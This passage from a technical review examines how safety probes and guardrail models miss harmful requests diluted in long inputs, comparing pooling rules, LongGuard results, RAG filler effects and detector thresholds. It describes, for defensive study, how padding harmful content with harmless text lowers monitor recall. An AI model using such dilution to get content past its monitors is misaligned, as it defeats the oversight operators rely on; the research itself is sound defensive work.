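Cunningham and colleagues proposed a similar repair, the maximum of an exponential moving average. They noticed that probes using the mean did worse on long inputs, where dangerous content can be a very small fraction of the text. Their moving average gives half the weight to the current token and halves the weight for each token before it. In the example, a stray token would need a score above 1 to cause a false alarm, so this rule is much closer to the maximum than to a ten-token mean. In tests on requests for information about biological weapons, the moving-average probe performed about as well as a separate language model that used at least 2% as much compute as the main model. The plain-mean probe did worse than a separate model that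 used 0.6%. The test data varied in many ways besides length, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dilution.

### Probes tested on prompts of 900,000 tokens

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested most of these rules under a much larger size shift. They used about 3,200 examples, nearly all short, to train probes that detect cyberattack requests. They also chose the thresholds on short prompts, then tested the probes on prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens.

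In the long attacks, the harmful request came before the added code repositories, after them or just before the last one. The short attacks have fewer than 10,000 tokens, so if the inserted requests were of similar length, the evidence share in the long prompts was about 1% at most. The long harmless prompts were built the same way from harmless coding requests in the short test set. The comparison between short and long harmless prompts is fairly clean because the added code is the main difference.

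The probes differ in how they score tokens and in how they pool the scores. Linear probes score each token by a weighted sum of its activations. The others first pass the activations through a small neural network, then use several "heads", each with its own token scores, and add up the heads' results. All figures are in percent.

| Probe and pooling rule | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged |
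|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69 | 99.13 | 1.05 | 0.5 |
| Linear probe, maximum of a moving average | 11.37 | 1.73 | 1.01 | 13.55 |
| Attention probe | 9.98 | 87.88 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Attention probe, with the maximum at test time | 8.35 | 0.0 | 1.88 | 43.97 |
| Maximum in training and at test time | 15.31 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 7.76 |
| Rolling window of ten tokens | 8.58 | 3.03 | 0.7 | 1.23 |
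| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40 | 1.34 | 0.6 | 1.17 |

The first two rows use the same training method and differ only in how the probe pools its scores at test time. Changing the pooling rule reduced the miss rate on long attacks from 99.13% to 1.73%. In the third and fourth rows, a similar pair, the miss rate fell from 87.88% to zero. The probes must therefore have given high scores to at least some tokens in the long attacks, and averaging hid those scores.

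In both pairs, the false positive rate on long prompts rose, as the formula for the maximum predicts. (Kramár and colleagues write that the attention probe flags too many long inputs, but according to their own results it flagged no long harmless prompts and missed most of the attacks.)

The attention probe with the maximum at test time flagged 1.88% of short harmless prompts and 43.97% of long ones. If errors were independent, the long prompts would have to be about 30 times as long as the short ones to produce this increase. They were at least 90 times as long if the short ones had at most 10,000 tokens, and probably far longer. This fits with errors coming in clusters, though the formula is only approximate for a probe that adds up several maxima.

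Training also contributed to these false alarms. In an attention probe, a harmless token can have a high score without affecting the result if its attention weight is low, so training does little to reduce that score. The maximum ignores attention weights, so when it is used at test time, those high scores can determine the result. A probe trained with the maximum from the start flagged only 7.76% of long harmless prompts.

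Using more heads made the problem worse. With 20 heads, the probe trained with the maximum flagged 82.14% of the long harmless prompts. Each head adds its own maximum to the total, and each maximum tends to rise with the number of tokens.

The rolling-window probe had the best balance among the probes in the table that trained only on short prompts. It uses attention weights rather than a plain average within each window, but a window has only ten tokens, so the weights have little room to spread out. Clusters of misleading words still caused false positives. When Kramár and colleagues tested short, harmless questions about security, such as how a well-known data breach happened, the probe flagged 6.71% of them, compared with 0.7% of ordinary short prompts.

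They also searched for new probes with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. The search started from an attention probe and covered about 2,500 designs. Both designs they chose for testing used something like the maximum for pooling. The final one missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of long harmless prompts.

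### How much depends on the threshold

The false positive rate of 43.97% applies to one threshold. Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds by minimizing a weighted error in which flagging an ordinary harmless prompt counted ten times as much as missing an attack. They also report results for a 50 to 1 ratio, which leads to stricter thresholds.

| Probe and pooling rule | Short attacks missed (%) | Long attacks missed (%) | Long harmless prompts flagged (%) |
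|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 29.93 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| Linear probe, maximum of a moving average | 18.10 | 4.76 | 4.19 |
| Attention probe | 19.49 | 92.21 | 0.00 |
| Attention probe, with the maximum at test time | 24.13 | 2.16 | 3.82 |
| Rolling window of ten tokens | 16.71 | 9.96 | 0.37 |

The attention probe with the maximum now flagged 3.82% of long harmless prompts and still found nearly 98% of the long attacks. So the maximum's failure on long prompts was largely due to the threshold, as the small correction in the normal-distribution example suggests. But the same threshold also applied to short prompts, and the probe's miss rate on those rose from 8.35% to 24.13%.

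A lower threshold for long prompts might also have helped the attention probe catch more attacks, since it flagged none of the 812 long harmless prompts in the test. Kramár and colleagues used one threshold for all lengths, so their results don't show how many more it would have caught. The mean probe would gain less, because at 900,000 tokens even a fairly strong signal hardly changes the average.

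### How certain the comparison is

Differences of one or two points between the better probes mean little. For the probes trained on short prompts, all the miss rates on long attacks are multiples of 1/231, so the test set apparently contained 231 long attacks. A miss rate of 3.03% is then 7 missed attacks, and 1.73% is 4. With 7 misses in 231, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 1.5% and 6%. The gap between 3% and 88% is far too large to be due to chance.

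The random starting values of a probe also affect its results. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe 100 times and kept the one with the lowest validation error. They estimated that if they repeated this process, the rolling-window probe would beat the ordinary attention probe in overall weighted error more than 99% of the time, but would beat the AlphaEvolve design only 51% of the time. The error bars on the overall results are wide, and they decline to recommend a single design.

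The linear probes may also be weaker than they need to be. On public text classification tasks, the linear probe had a median AUC of 0.81, while an ordinary logistic regression from earlier research reached about 0.95. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to training settings that they had tuned for larger probes. Better training might have improved the mean probe's results, but it would not have removed the dilution.

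All the long-prompt results come from one domain, cyberattack requests, and one language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The public tasks covered other subjects, including ethics, truthfulness and news, and used a different model, Gemma 2 9B. They involved no size shift, and the attention probe did slightly better on them than the same probe with the maximum. The formulas lead us to expect this, because attention pooling works well as long as the evidence share stays close to its training value.

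### Learning from inputs with little evidence

A low evidence share can also make a classifier harder to train. Mean pooling gives each of the n tokens 1/n of the influence on the output, so a training example with one informative token among thousands provides a very weak signal about that token.

Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, compare max and mean pooling in a network that first computes a set of features for each token. They compare the squared size of the gradient, which training uses to update the network. If at most s of an input's T tokens are informative for any one feature, this quantity is larger with max pooling by a factor on the order of (T/s)², or roughly a million for one informative token among 1,000. The theorem assumes that uninformative tokens contribute exactly nothing, and Fujikawa and Sato point out that larger gradients don't guarantee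 faster training. They also trained their networks with Adam, which rescales gradients, so much of the difference may disappear in practice.

Their experiments compare the two rules in otherwise identical networks that detect factual errors in language models' answers. On short answers, which averaged between 6 and 35 tokens, the maximum scored higher in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by about 2 points of AUC on average. The experiments also covered longer answers at two length limits.

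| Model that wrote the answers | Average answer length (tokens) | AUC with the mean | AUC with the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 188 | 0.768 | 0.781 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 391 | 0.851 | 0.861 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 237 | 0.669 | 0.750 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 922 | 0.728 | 0.849 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 241 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 983 | 0.742 | 0.788 |

Max pooling's advantage grew with answer length for two of the three models. But the detectors were trained and tested on answers of the same length, so there was no size shift. Nobody measured what share of each answer was wrong, and the prompts and the proportion of incorrect answers also changed with the length limit. For the 70B model, only 35 of the longer training answers contained errors.

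The accuracy of max pooling depends on whether the network computes features before or after taking the maximum. Fujikawa and Sato's network computes them first and takes the maximum of each feature separately, so different tokens can supply different features. When they took the maximum of the raw activations and computed the features afterwards, it did worse than the mean in 9 of the 12 short-answer tests. A large raw activation may not indicate evidence by itself, but the network learns features that are large when the evidence is present.

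Keeping separate maxima could also help with labels that need two kinds of evidence. If one feature detects sand and another detects water, a classifier can require both before it calls a picture a beach, which it can't do with a single maximum over finished scores.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* warns that training with the maximum can be unstable, because all the credit or blame goes to a single instance. Gildenblat and colleagues try to reduce this problem with certainty pooling. They run the classifier several times with random parts of the network switched off and measure how much each instance's score varies. They then pick the instance with the highest score relative to this variation, so a high but unstable score is less likely to decide the result.

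One test compared certainty pooling with attention pooling on bags of 100 handwritten digits. Each positive bag contained exactly one 9, so its evidence share was 1%. With 50 to 150 training bags, both methods rarely produced a good classifier. Certainty pooling did better with 200 to 300 bags, and attention pooling performed about as well with 350 to 500. In an easier version with an evidence share of 10%, both methods were nearly perfect with only 200 bags. These comparisons average the best 10 of 20 training runs, which makes every method look more reliable than it is.

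Gildenblat and colleagues' second test used slides of lymph nodes, some of which contained cancer. During training they drew 128 random image tiles from each slide, but at test time they used all the tiles, which averaged about 15,000 per slide in the training data. They don't discuss this as a size shift, but it changes almost nothing except the bag size, because random sampling keeps the expected evidence share the same. Certainty pooling had the highest AUC for every amount of training data. But AUC measures only whether cancerous slides score higher than healthy ones, so a general rise in scores could make the old threshold useless without lowering the AUC.

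The small samples also make some training labels wrong. In most of the cancerous test slides, less than 1% of the tiles contained tumour. At 1%, a random sample of 128 tiles has a 28% chance of containing no tumour, but it is still labelled "cancer". Gildenblat and colleagues nevertheless found that sampling improved their results considerably, because it reduced overfitting.

### Training on long prompts and calling a second model

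In the last row of Kramár and colleagues' first table, an attention probe that was also trained on long prompts did about as well on them as the rolling window. Neither its miss rate nor its false positive rate is consistent with the 231 attacks and 812 harmless prompts used in the other tests, so it was probably tested on a slightly different set, perhaps because some of the long prompts were used to train it.

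Training on long prompts took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. A prompt of a million tokens produces a million sets of activations, which didn't all fit in the processors' memory, so the software had to keep moving data in and out. The rolling window avoids this, but it requires someone to guess in advance how long the relevant passage will be, which training on long prompts does not.

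A cascade combines a cheap probe with an expensive language model. It accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper threshold, and lets the language model decide if the score is in between. Kramár and colleagues combined the rolling-window probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the cascade had its lowest overall error when the language model handled about 8% of the prompts. Another setting cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt and still had a lower error than Flash alone. Most of these differences are within the error bars, and Kramár and colleagues didn't publish separate cascade results for long and short prompts.

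Long prompts can also cause the language model in a cascade to miss more attacks. Flash-Lite missed 55.41% of the long attacks and 11.37% of the short ones. The larger Flash missed 6.06% of the long attacks and 8.58% of the short ones.

A cascade can't correct for a first stage that dilutes the evidence. In the example with a 200-token harmful passage among 100,000 tokens, the mean score is −0.99, while a harmless document scores −1.00. The probe would confidently classify the document as harmless, so the language model would never receive it.

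A first stage with too many false alarms finds the threats but loses the savings. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the cost for harmless inputs as

total cost = cost of the first stage + f × cost of the second stage,

where f is the fraction of harmless inputs that the first stage passes on. They use 0.1% of the main model's cost as an illustrative figure for a probe. Suppose the second stage costs as much as the main model, and the first stage passes on every prompt it would otherwise have flagged. With the rolling window's false positive rate of 1.23% on long prompts, the total is about 1.3% of the main model's cost. With the attention probe that uses the maximum at test time, f is 43.97% and the total rises to about 44%.

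## Experiments that separate evidence share from length

Adding harmless text to a document makes it longer and lowers its evidence share. To find out which change causes a classifier's errors, an experiment has to hold one of them fixed. For mean pooling, the formula already shows that the cause is the share, because it includes the share but not the length. Most guardrails are complete language models without a simple pooling rule, so finding the cause requires an experiment.

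Chen and colleagues designed LongGuard to separate evidence share from length. They took about 15,200 labelled passages (user prompts and model responses) from 17 public safety test sets and surrounded each with Wikipedia text to make texts of 256 to 32,768 words. The passage stood at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between. A 100-word passage makes up 39% of a 256-word text but only 0.3% of a 32,768-word text. As a control, they filled the same lengths with copies of a single harmful passage, which keeps the evidence share at 100% at any length.

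With Wikipedia filler, average recall fell from 76.0% at 256 words to 25.1% at 32,768 words. With copies, which made the evidence grow with the text, it fell much less, from 85.4% to 67.5%.

### Differences between guardrails

The averages combine guardrails that lost almost no recall with others that lost nearly all of it. The table gives the recall of some of these guardrails, in percent, with Wikipedia filler.

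| Guardrail | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 78.6 | 68.9 |
| PolyGuard | 91.9 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 74.4 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, strict | 87.9 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 62.8 | 33.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, loose | 56.5 | 44.5 | 39.3 | 31.1 | 10.3 |
| NemotronGuardV2 | 64.4 | 47.3 | 17.1 | 21.7 | 25.1 |
| LlamaGuard4 | 55.5 | 25.1 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
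| WildGuard | 86.4 | 76.3 | 13.7 | 2.3 | 0.1 |

Chen and colleagues count 15 guardrails, but the 15 rows of their full table cover only 13 models. Two versions of Qwen3Guard can also answer "controversial". Each has one row for a strict setting, which treats that answer as unsafe, and one for a loose setting, which treats it as safe. The averages of 76.0% and 25.1% match the 13 models when both Qwen3Guard versions use the strict setting. Over all 15 rows, recall fell from 73.1% to 23.0%, nearly the same loss.

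The paper describes the decline as monotonic, which is true of the averages but not of every guardrail. NemotronGuardV2's recall rose by 8 points between 4,096 and 32,768 words, and NemotronGuardV3 and LlamaGuard4 also had slightly higher recall at 32,768 words than at 16,384.

At 32,768 words, 39.7% of WildGuard's outputs and 36.0% of NemotronGuardV3's didn't follow the required format. Chen and colleagues counted each of these as an error, so part of the lost recall comes from outputs that gave no usable answer.

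The fraction of harmless passages that the guardrails correctly passed as safe changed by only 1.3 points on average. It rose in 11 of the 15 rows and fell in the four with the most unusable outputs. Longer filler apparently made most guardrails more likely to answer "safe", whether or not the text contained anything harmful.

### Weaknesses of the repetition control

If the effects of length and evidence share were additive, length would account for 17.9 of the 50.9 points of lost recall, and the falling evidence share for the other 33. This split is rough because the copies differ from the filler texts in more than their evidence share.

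Copies put harmful text at every position, including the start and the end, where guardrails detect it most easily. In 16,384-word prompts with filler, recall was about 31 points higher when the passage was at either end than when it was at a point in between. Some of the copies' advantage may therefore come from their position.

A 32,768-word text that repeats a 100-word passage about 328 times is also unusual as a whole, even if the passage is familiar. A guardrail might flag the text because heavy repetition looks suspicious, or miss it because the repetition disrupts its processing, so this could bias the control in either direction.

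Context limits are a third problem. WildGuard uses a version of Mistral 7B that accepts about 32,000 tokens, and 32,768 English words usually exceed that limit. If the software cuts off the excess, it may remove the only harmful passage from a text padded with filler, while a text made of copies of the passage would still contain hundreds of them. Truncation would therefore look like an effect of evidence share. When the passage was at the very end of the prompt, recall dropped from 55.5% at 16,384 words to 31.3% at 32,768. Truncation may have caused this drop, but unusable outputs could have too.

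Chen and colleagues support their conclusion by sorting the filler texts by evidence share. When the passage made up at least half of the text, the guardrails found 73.7% of harmful prompts and 83.5% of harmful responses. When it made up less than 0.5%, they found 31.7% and 33.6%. But a share below 0.5% requires a text more than 200 times as long as the passage, so this comparison still does not separate the effect of share from that of length.

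### Attention and scores inside the guardrails

In six of the guardrails, Chen and colleagues measured how much attention the token position that produces the verdict gives to the harmful passage, the filler and the fixed wording of the prompt template.

As the texts with filler grew from 256 to 32,768 words, a factor of 128, attention to the passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. It would have fallen much further if every word had received equal attention. In the texts with copies, attention to the harmful text was higher at 32,768 words than at 256.

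The researchers also computed a margin, the model's score for "unsafe" minus its score for "safe". A positive margin means the guardrail labels the text unsafe. With filler, margins fell in all six guardrails, and in several of them the margins of many harmful texts fell below zero. With copies, margins did not fall systematically.

The copies lost an average of 17.9 points of recall across all 13 models. This loss could be compatible with the stable margins if it came mainly from the other seven models, or from unusable outputs, which the margin does not measure.

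Across 48 combinations of six guardrails and eight lengths, the correlation after controlling for length was 0.65 between attention and margin, and 0.83 between margin and recall. This is consistent with lost attention lowering the margin, which in turn lowers recall, but 48 points from six guardrails can't prove it.

Chen and colleagues provide more direct evidence from two interventions on texts of 8,192 words or more. When they hid the filler from the guardrails' attention and left the harmful passage visible, recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they hid the passage and left an equal amount of filler visible, the guardrails flagged 24.0% of the texts. Shortening the visible text therefore doesn't help unless the harmful passage remains. That 24.0% were flagged without the passage also suggests that some flags on the full texts were correct only by chance.

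The baseline of 47.8% is higher than the roughly 40% that the main results imply for the same six guardrails at these lengths, so the samples or the scoring probably differed. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) found in a test of language models that hiding text can itself cause errors, so the gain of 22 points may understate the damage that the filler does.

The other intervention changed individual attention heads. The 5% of heads that attended most to the harmful passage accounted for 28% to 52% of all the attention it received. Chen and colleagues selected the 5% of heads that favored the passage over the filler most consistently across lengths, and multiplied their attention to the passage by eight. This raised recall by 6.4 points, while the same change in randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. The gain was small compared with the gain from hiding all the filler.

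The guardrails probably inherited most of these heads from the general language models they are based on. The ranking of heads by attention to the passage was similar before and after guardrail training, with a correlation of at least 0.74 in every pair. Guardrail training mostly strengthened heads that already picked out such passages.

### Chunking, sharpening and routing by length

Chen and colleagues propose two repairs that need no retraining.

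- **Chunked detection** cuts the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, runs the guardrail on each and reports a threat if any piece is unsafe. A 100-word passage that made up 0.3% of the document makes up 39% of a 256-word piece.
- **Attention-head sharpening** lowers the softmax temperature in the heads that favor harmful passages. Halving the temperature squares the ratio between two tokens' weights, so a token with 20 times the weight of another gets 400 times its weight.

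A routing rule determines when to use them. The guardrail first runs on the whole input, and an "unsafe" verdict is final. Otherwise, the rule looks up the best setting for the input's length and type (prompt or response) in a table, and the guardrail runs again with that setting. For some combinations of length and type, the table lists no repair. Chen and colleagues chose the settings on 70% of the passages and tested them on the rest.

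The table gives F1 scores in percent for Wikipedia filler, averaged over all lengths. The last two rows show resource use. The amount of text processed is relative to a single run of the guardrail.

| | No repair | Chunked detection | Head sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3 | 50.0 | 77.4 | 63.5 |
| NemotronGuardV2 | 48.4 | 79.6 | 75.0 |
| NemotronGuardV3 | 53.8 | 82.8 | 75.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 75.9 | 84.4 | 79.0 |
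| Qwen3Guard-Gen, strict | 80.3 | 85.2 | 83.3 |
| PolyGuard | 80.8 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| Average F1 | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
| False positive rate (%) | 16.9 | 29.4 | 21.9 |
| Text processed at 32,768 words | 1 | 2.94 | 1.76 |

The three guardrails with the lowest F1 scores before the repair gained the most, and chunked detection helped more than sharpening in every case. The improvement came with a false positive rate of 29.4%, which would be far too high for most services. Part of the gain may come from making the guardrails more likely to output "unsafe", which a lower threshold would also do.

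Routing contributed little to the average F1 score. A single fixed chunking setting reached 80.4%, and choosing the setting by length raised this to 81.2%. The full rule reached 82.0%.

False alarms accumulate over chunks, as they do with max pooling. Without routing, chunks of 512 words gave a false positive rate of 34.9% on texts of 32,768 words, and chunks of 64 words gave 75.5%. If errors in different chunks were independent, these rates would be close to 100%, because a single chunk at 256 words had a rate of 14.2%. The rates probably stay lower because most chunks contain only filler that Chen and colleagues had already screened. False alarms would probably grow faster on ordinary, unscreened documents.

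Head sharpening had a better balance of errors on two further test sets of long model responses padded with Wikipedia text. On the first, F1 rose from 51.8% to 71.4% and the false positive rate fell from 26.3% to 20.4%. On the second, F1 rose from 53.6% to 68.8% and the false positive rate fell from 24.9% to 15.8%. Chunked detection reached higher F1 scores, 78.5% and 76.0% respectively. It also works with a guardrail hosted by someone else, whereas sharpening requires access to the model's internal computations.

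### Varying share and length independently

Repetition allows only one evidence share, 100%. Testing other shares requires mixing harmful and harmless text in controlled proportions. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, built such mixtures from social media posts and Wikipedia comments. They asked three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to identify the harmful sentences in a numbered list. Recall here is the fraction of harmful sentences that a model identifies.

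The lists contained 600 to 6,000 tokens, or up to 30,000 for two models. Harmful sentences made up 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of each list. The researchers tested every combination of length and share with 128 random lists, so they could vary either one while holding the other fixed.

At a fixed length, the models found a larger fraction of the harmful sentences when those sentences were more common. Recall also fell as the lists grew longer, but the models had to name every harmful sentence. With sentences of about 30 tokens and a share of 25%, a 600-token list requires naming 5 sentences and a 6,000-token list requires naming 50. A classifier that gives one verdict per document doesn't have to do this, so its losses from length could be smaller.

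In the paper's detailed results, recall and precision (the fraction of flagged sentences that are harmful) both kept improving as the share of harmful content rose to 50%. Only macro-F1 levelled off or dipped above 25%. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless sentences, so it can fall while the detection of harmful sentences improves. These results differ from the abstract, which reports that performance peaks at a share of 25% and declines when harmful content is sparse or dominant.

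The following invented figures for a list of 200 sentences show how this can happen.

| | Share of 25% | Share of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sentences found | 35 of 50 | 75 of 100 |
| Harmless sentences flagged | 30 of 150 | 35 of 100 |
| Recall | 70% | 75% |
| Precision | 54% | 68% |
| F1 for harmful sentences | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| F1 for harmless sentences | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

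Precision is a poor guide to the effect of evidence share because it rises with the share even when the model judges each sentence the same way. If a model always found 70% of harmful sentences and wrongly flagged 20% of harmless ones, its precision would be 16% at a share of 5% and 78% at a share of 50%. Recall doesn't automatically change with the share, so the rise in recall is the evidence that dilution matters.

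In another experiment, Ghorbanpour and Fraser kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones. Recall fell again, but this experiment changes both the length of the text and the share of it that is harmful, as adding Wikipedia filler does.

The models also applied a different standard to sentences in a list. When LLaMA-3 saw the sentences of a hate speech dataset one at a time, it flagged 71% of them, although only 38% were hateful. In lists, it flagged a fraction close to the true share, but often picked the wrong sentences. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a list gives the model a better idea of how many sentences to flag without helping it decide which.

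### One document or ten

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) added Wikipedia passages to 6,795 harmful queries, imitating systems that look up documents before answering a question. With five passages, five guardrails changed their verdict on 10.9% of the queries on average, and 72% of these changes were from right to wrong. Most of the changes already appeared with a single passage, so She, Peterson and colleagues doubt that length or the number of documents is the main cause. If dilution were the main problem, each additional harmless document should have made the guardrails miss more.

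However, their measure counts a corrected mistake and a new mistake alike. For Llama Guard 4, 55.1% of the changed verdicts were changes for the worse with one passage, and 94.7% were with ten. Since every query was harmful, the net loss of recall is the number of changes for the worse minus the number for the better. As a share of all changes, this difference rose from about 10% with one passage to 89% with ten for Llama Guard 4, and from about 1% to 50% for Llama Guard 3. For these two guardrails, the net loss kept growing even though the number of changed verdicts grew more slowly.

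The number of passages had little effect on the verdicts of the two GPT-oss models. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, which builds on the smaller of them, also lost the least recall in LongGuard. Some models are evidently much less affected by a low evidence share than others.

She and colleagues also tested 1,569 harmless queries, many of which look harmful. Only a third of the verdict changes were for the worse, and false positives fell overall. Harmless documents therefore make guardrails more likely to answer "safe" regardless of the query. This agrees with LongGuard, where most guardrails judged more harmless texts safe as the filler grew.

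### Blank, hidden and competing filler

Several question-answering experiments try to isolate the effect of length by making the filler as neutral as possible. In *Same Task, More Tokens*, Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) gave language models true-or-false questions that required two facts from a text. With irrelevant filler, average accuracy fell from 92% to 68% as the text grew to 3,000 tokens. Accuracy also fell when the text contained only copies of the two relevant paragraphs, though less so for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These models are now old, but Chen and colleagues found a similar loss with copies.

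Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, measured how well models find evidence separately from how well they use it. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite all the relevant text for 970 of 1,000 exam questions, but its accuracy dropped by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the filler consisted of spaces, and when the researchers hid the filler from the model's attention. They conclude that input length alone reduces performance.

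The effect of spaces varied widely between models. On the same exam, 30,000 spaces lowered GPT-4o's score by 1.0 point and Claude 3.5's by 67.6 points. The Claude figures may be unreliable, because its scores on two different tasks are identical at every length, which looks like a copying error.

Liu argues that hiding the filler is not a fair test of length. It leaves the evidence and the question thousands of positions apart with nothing in between, which doesn't occur in training. Liu had a model recall a four-digit code from one sentence in a long text. With 32,000 tokens of visible random numbers around that sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B was almost always right. When Liu hid the same numbers but kept the positions the same, accuracy fell by 46 points.

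The code sentence is less than 0.1% of a 32,000-token text, so a tiny evidence share isn't enough to make a model fail. Accuracy depended on the kind of filler. When Liu replaced the neutral text with sentences of the same form about other codes, accuracy fell to 11–21% in texts of 8,000 tokens or more.

Much of that loss was unavoidable, however. Some of the added sentences gave a different code for the same thing the question asked about, and nothing in the text indicated which code was right. With one such rival code, even a perfect reader would be right only half the time. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 25% to 52% with at least one rival code and 97% to 100% without one, so similar sentences alone caused few errors at these lengths. Every text of 4,096 tokens or more contained a rival code, so we can't tell from this test whether similar sentences alone would cause errors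 in longer texts.

Liu's question names what to look for, while a guardrail has to notice any kind of harm. This probably explains why a small model can find one sentence among 32,000 tokens of neutral text but guardrails lose two thirds of their recall in filtered Wikipedia articles. Liu also measured attention and found that the weight on the evidence predicted errors better than length did, explaining 35% to 58% of the variation, compared with 2% to 8% for length. As in LongGuard, this is a correlation and doesn't establish cause.

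### Familiar share and evidence share fall together

In LongGuard, the evidence is also the part of the text most familiar to guardrails. The harmful passages come from public safety test sets, including some from the WildGuard and NemotronGuard developers. Unlike Wikipedia articles, these passages resemble the short prompts and responses that guardrails are trained on. Adding Wikipedia text therefore lowers both the evidence share and the familiar share, so the main experiment doesn't show which one matters. The control doesn't show this either, because its copies keep both shares high.

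Changing the source of the filler comes closer to testing familiarity, because length and evidence share stay the same. Chen and colleagues did this with 800 passages and six guardrails.

| Filler | Recall at 256 words (%) | Recall at 32,768 words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a chatbot | 68.7 | 27.3 |
| Source code | 83.7 | 49.0 |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 71.7 | 38.7 |

Conversations did the most harm of any filler, even though they are closest to a guardrail's usual input, which suggests that unfamiliar filler is not the main problem. A harmful request may stand out more clearly against source code than among other requests, which would fit Liu's view that similar material competes for attention. However, each figure rests on only 50 harmful passages, and the fillers differ in language, topic and format as well as in familiarity.

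The fillers may also differ in how likely a guardrail is to flag them. Chen and colleagues describe their strict filter only for English Wikipedia. An unfiltered conversation might contain something that a guardrail flags, and the flag would count as a success even if the guardrail missed the intended passage.

Comparisons between related and unrelated filler give mixed results. Chen and colleagues found that Wikipedia text on the same topic as the passage raised recall by 1.7 to 4.5 points compared with random Wikipedia text. They suggest that related text keeps the guardrail sensitive to the risk. She and colleagues found that replacing related passages with random ones made three of the five guardrails more stable at screening queries and the other two less stable. Levy and colleagues found that, for most models, book excerpts harmed performance more than paragraphs from the same task,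 although they had expected filler from a different source to be easier to ignore.

Similarity to the evidence and familiarity from training are different properties. Language models train on vast numbers of books, so a book excerpt may be more familiar to them than an artificial paragraph about who is standing in which room. A guardrail also has two kinds of training data, the general text used to train its language model and a much smaller set of labelled examples. Wikipedia is familiar from the general text but probably not from the labelled examples.

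Ghorbanpour and Fraser come closest to changing only the evidence share. Their harmful and harmless sentences come from the same collections of posts and comments, so the style and source of the filler stay the same when the share changes. The drop in recall at low shares is therefore hard to attribute to unfamiliar filler. But they did not vary how familiar the filler was, and their models had no special training on the task.

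None of these experiments varies only the filler's familiarity. Researchers could do this by keeping the harmful passage, its position and the total length fixed while comparing filler from the classifier's own training sources with filler from elsewhere. They would first need to check that the classifier gives both kinds of filler equally low scores when there is no harmful passage. Otherwise, a difference in recall could come from the filler's own scores, as in the earlier example of mean pooling over source code.

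## Thresholds and confidence at different input sizes

A change in input length can alter a classifier's error rates even when the evidence share stays at 100%. If an AI model wrote a whole essay, every word is evidence of who wrote it, whether a detector sees the full essay or only the first paragraph. The detector's error rates can still be very different on the two, because an average over the paragraph's 50 words varies more by chance than an average over the essay's 500.

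### How averaging changes the error rates

Suppose a detector averages its scores for every token in a text and labels the text "AI" if the average is above a threshold. Suppose also that the token scores on human-written text are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average of n scores then has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 tokens. For a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold has to be 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.233.

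With 25 tokens, the standard deviation is 0.2, so the same threshold is 1.17 standard deviations above the mean and 12% of human texts exceed it. With 400 tokens, only about 2 in a million exceed it. The table also gives recall for AI-written texts whose token scores average 0.25.

| Tokens | Standard deviation of the average | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 12% | 53% |
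| 100 | 0.10 | 1% | 57% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.0002% | 63% |

Recall changes by only 10 points over this range, so an operator who tracked recall alone could easily overlook the rise in false positives.

The error rates can change even when the detector ranks texts equally well at both lengths. Suppose AI texts score 0.2 on average at 100 tokens, and every score, human or AI, is twice as large at 25 tokens. Doubling keeps the scores in the same order, so the AUC is 0.92 at both lengths. But if the threshold stays at 0.233, the false positive rate rises from 1% to 12% and recall rises from 37% to 80%.

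Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, derive a general formula. If a threshold is z standard deviations above the human mean at n₀ tokens, its false positive rate at n tokens is

1 − Φ(z × √(n/n₀)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The formula assumes that the mean score of human text is the same at every length.

Neighbouring tokens usually have correlated scores, but this hardly changes the result. The average score of n correlated tokens might vary as much as that of 0.54n independent tokens, the ratio in Janga and Zhan's simulation. The same ratio applies at both lengths, so it cancels out of n/n₀, and a threshold that gives 1% false positives at 100 tokens still gives about 12% at 25.

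Correlation across the whole text weakens the effect. For example, an author's style might raise or lower all the scores in a text together, and averaging more tokens doesn't remove this shared part. If the scores of any two tokens in a text have a correlation of 0.01, the variance of the average is 0.01 + 0.99/n. A threshold with 1% false positives at 100 tokens then gives 7% at 25 tokens and 0.2% at 400. With a correlation of 0.1, those two rates are 1.9% and 0.8%.

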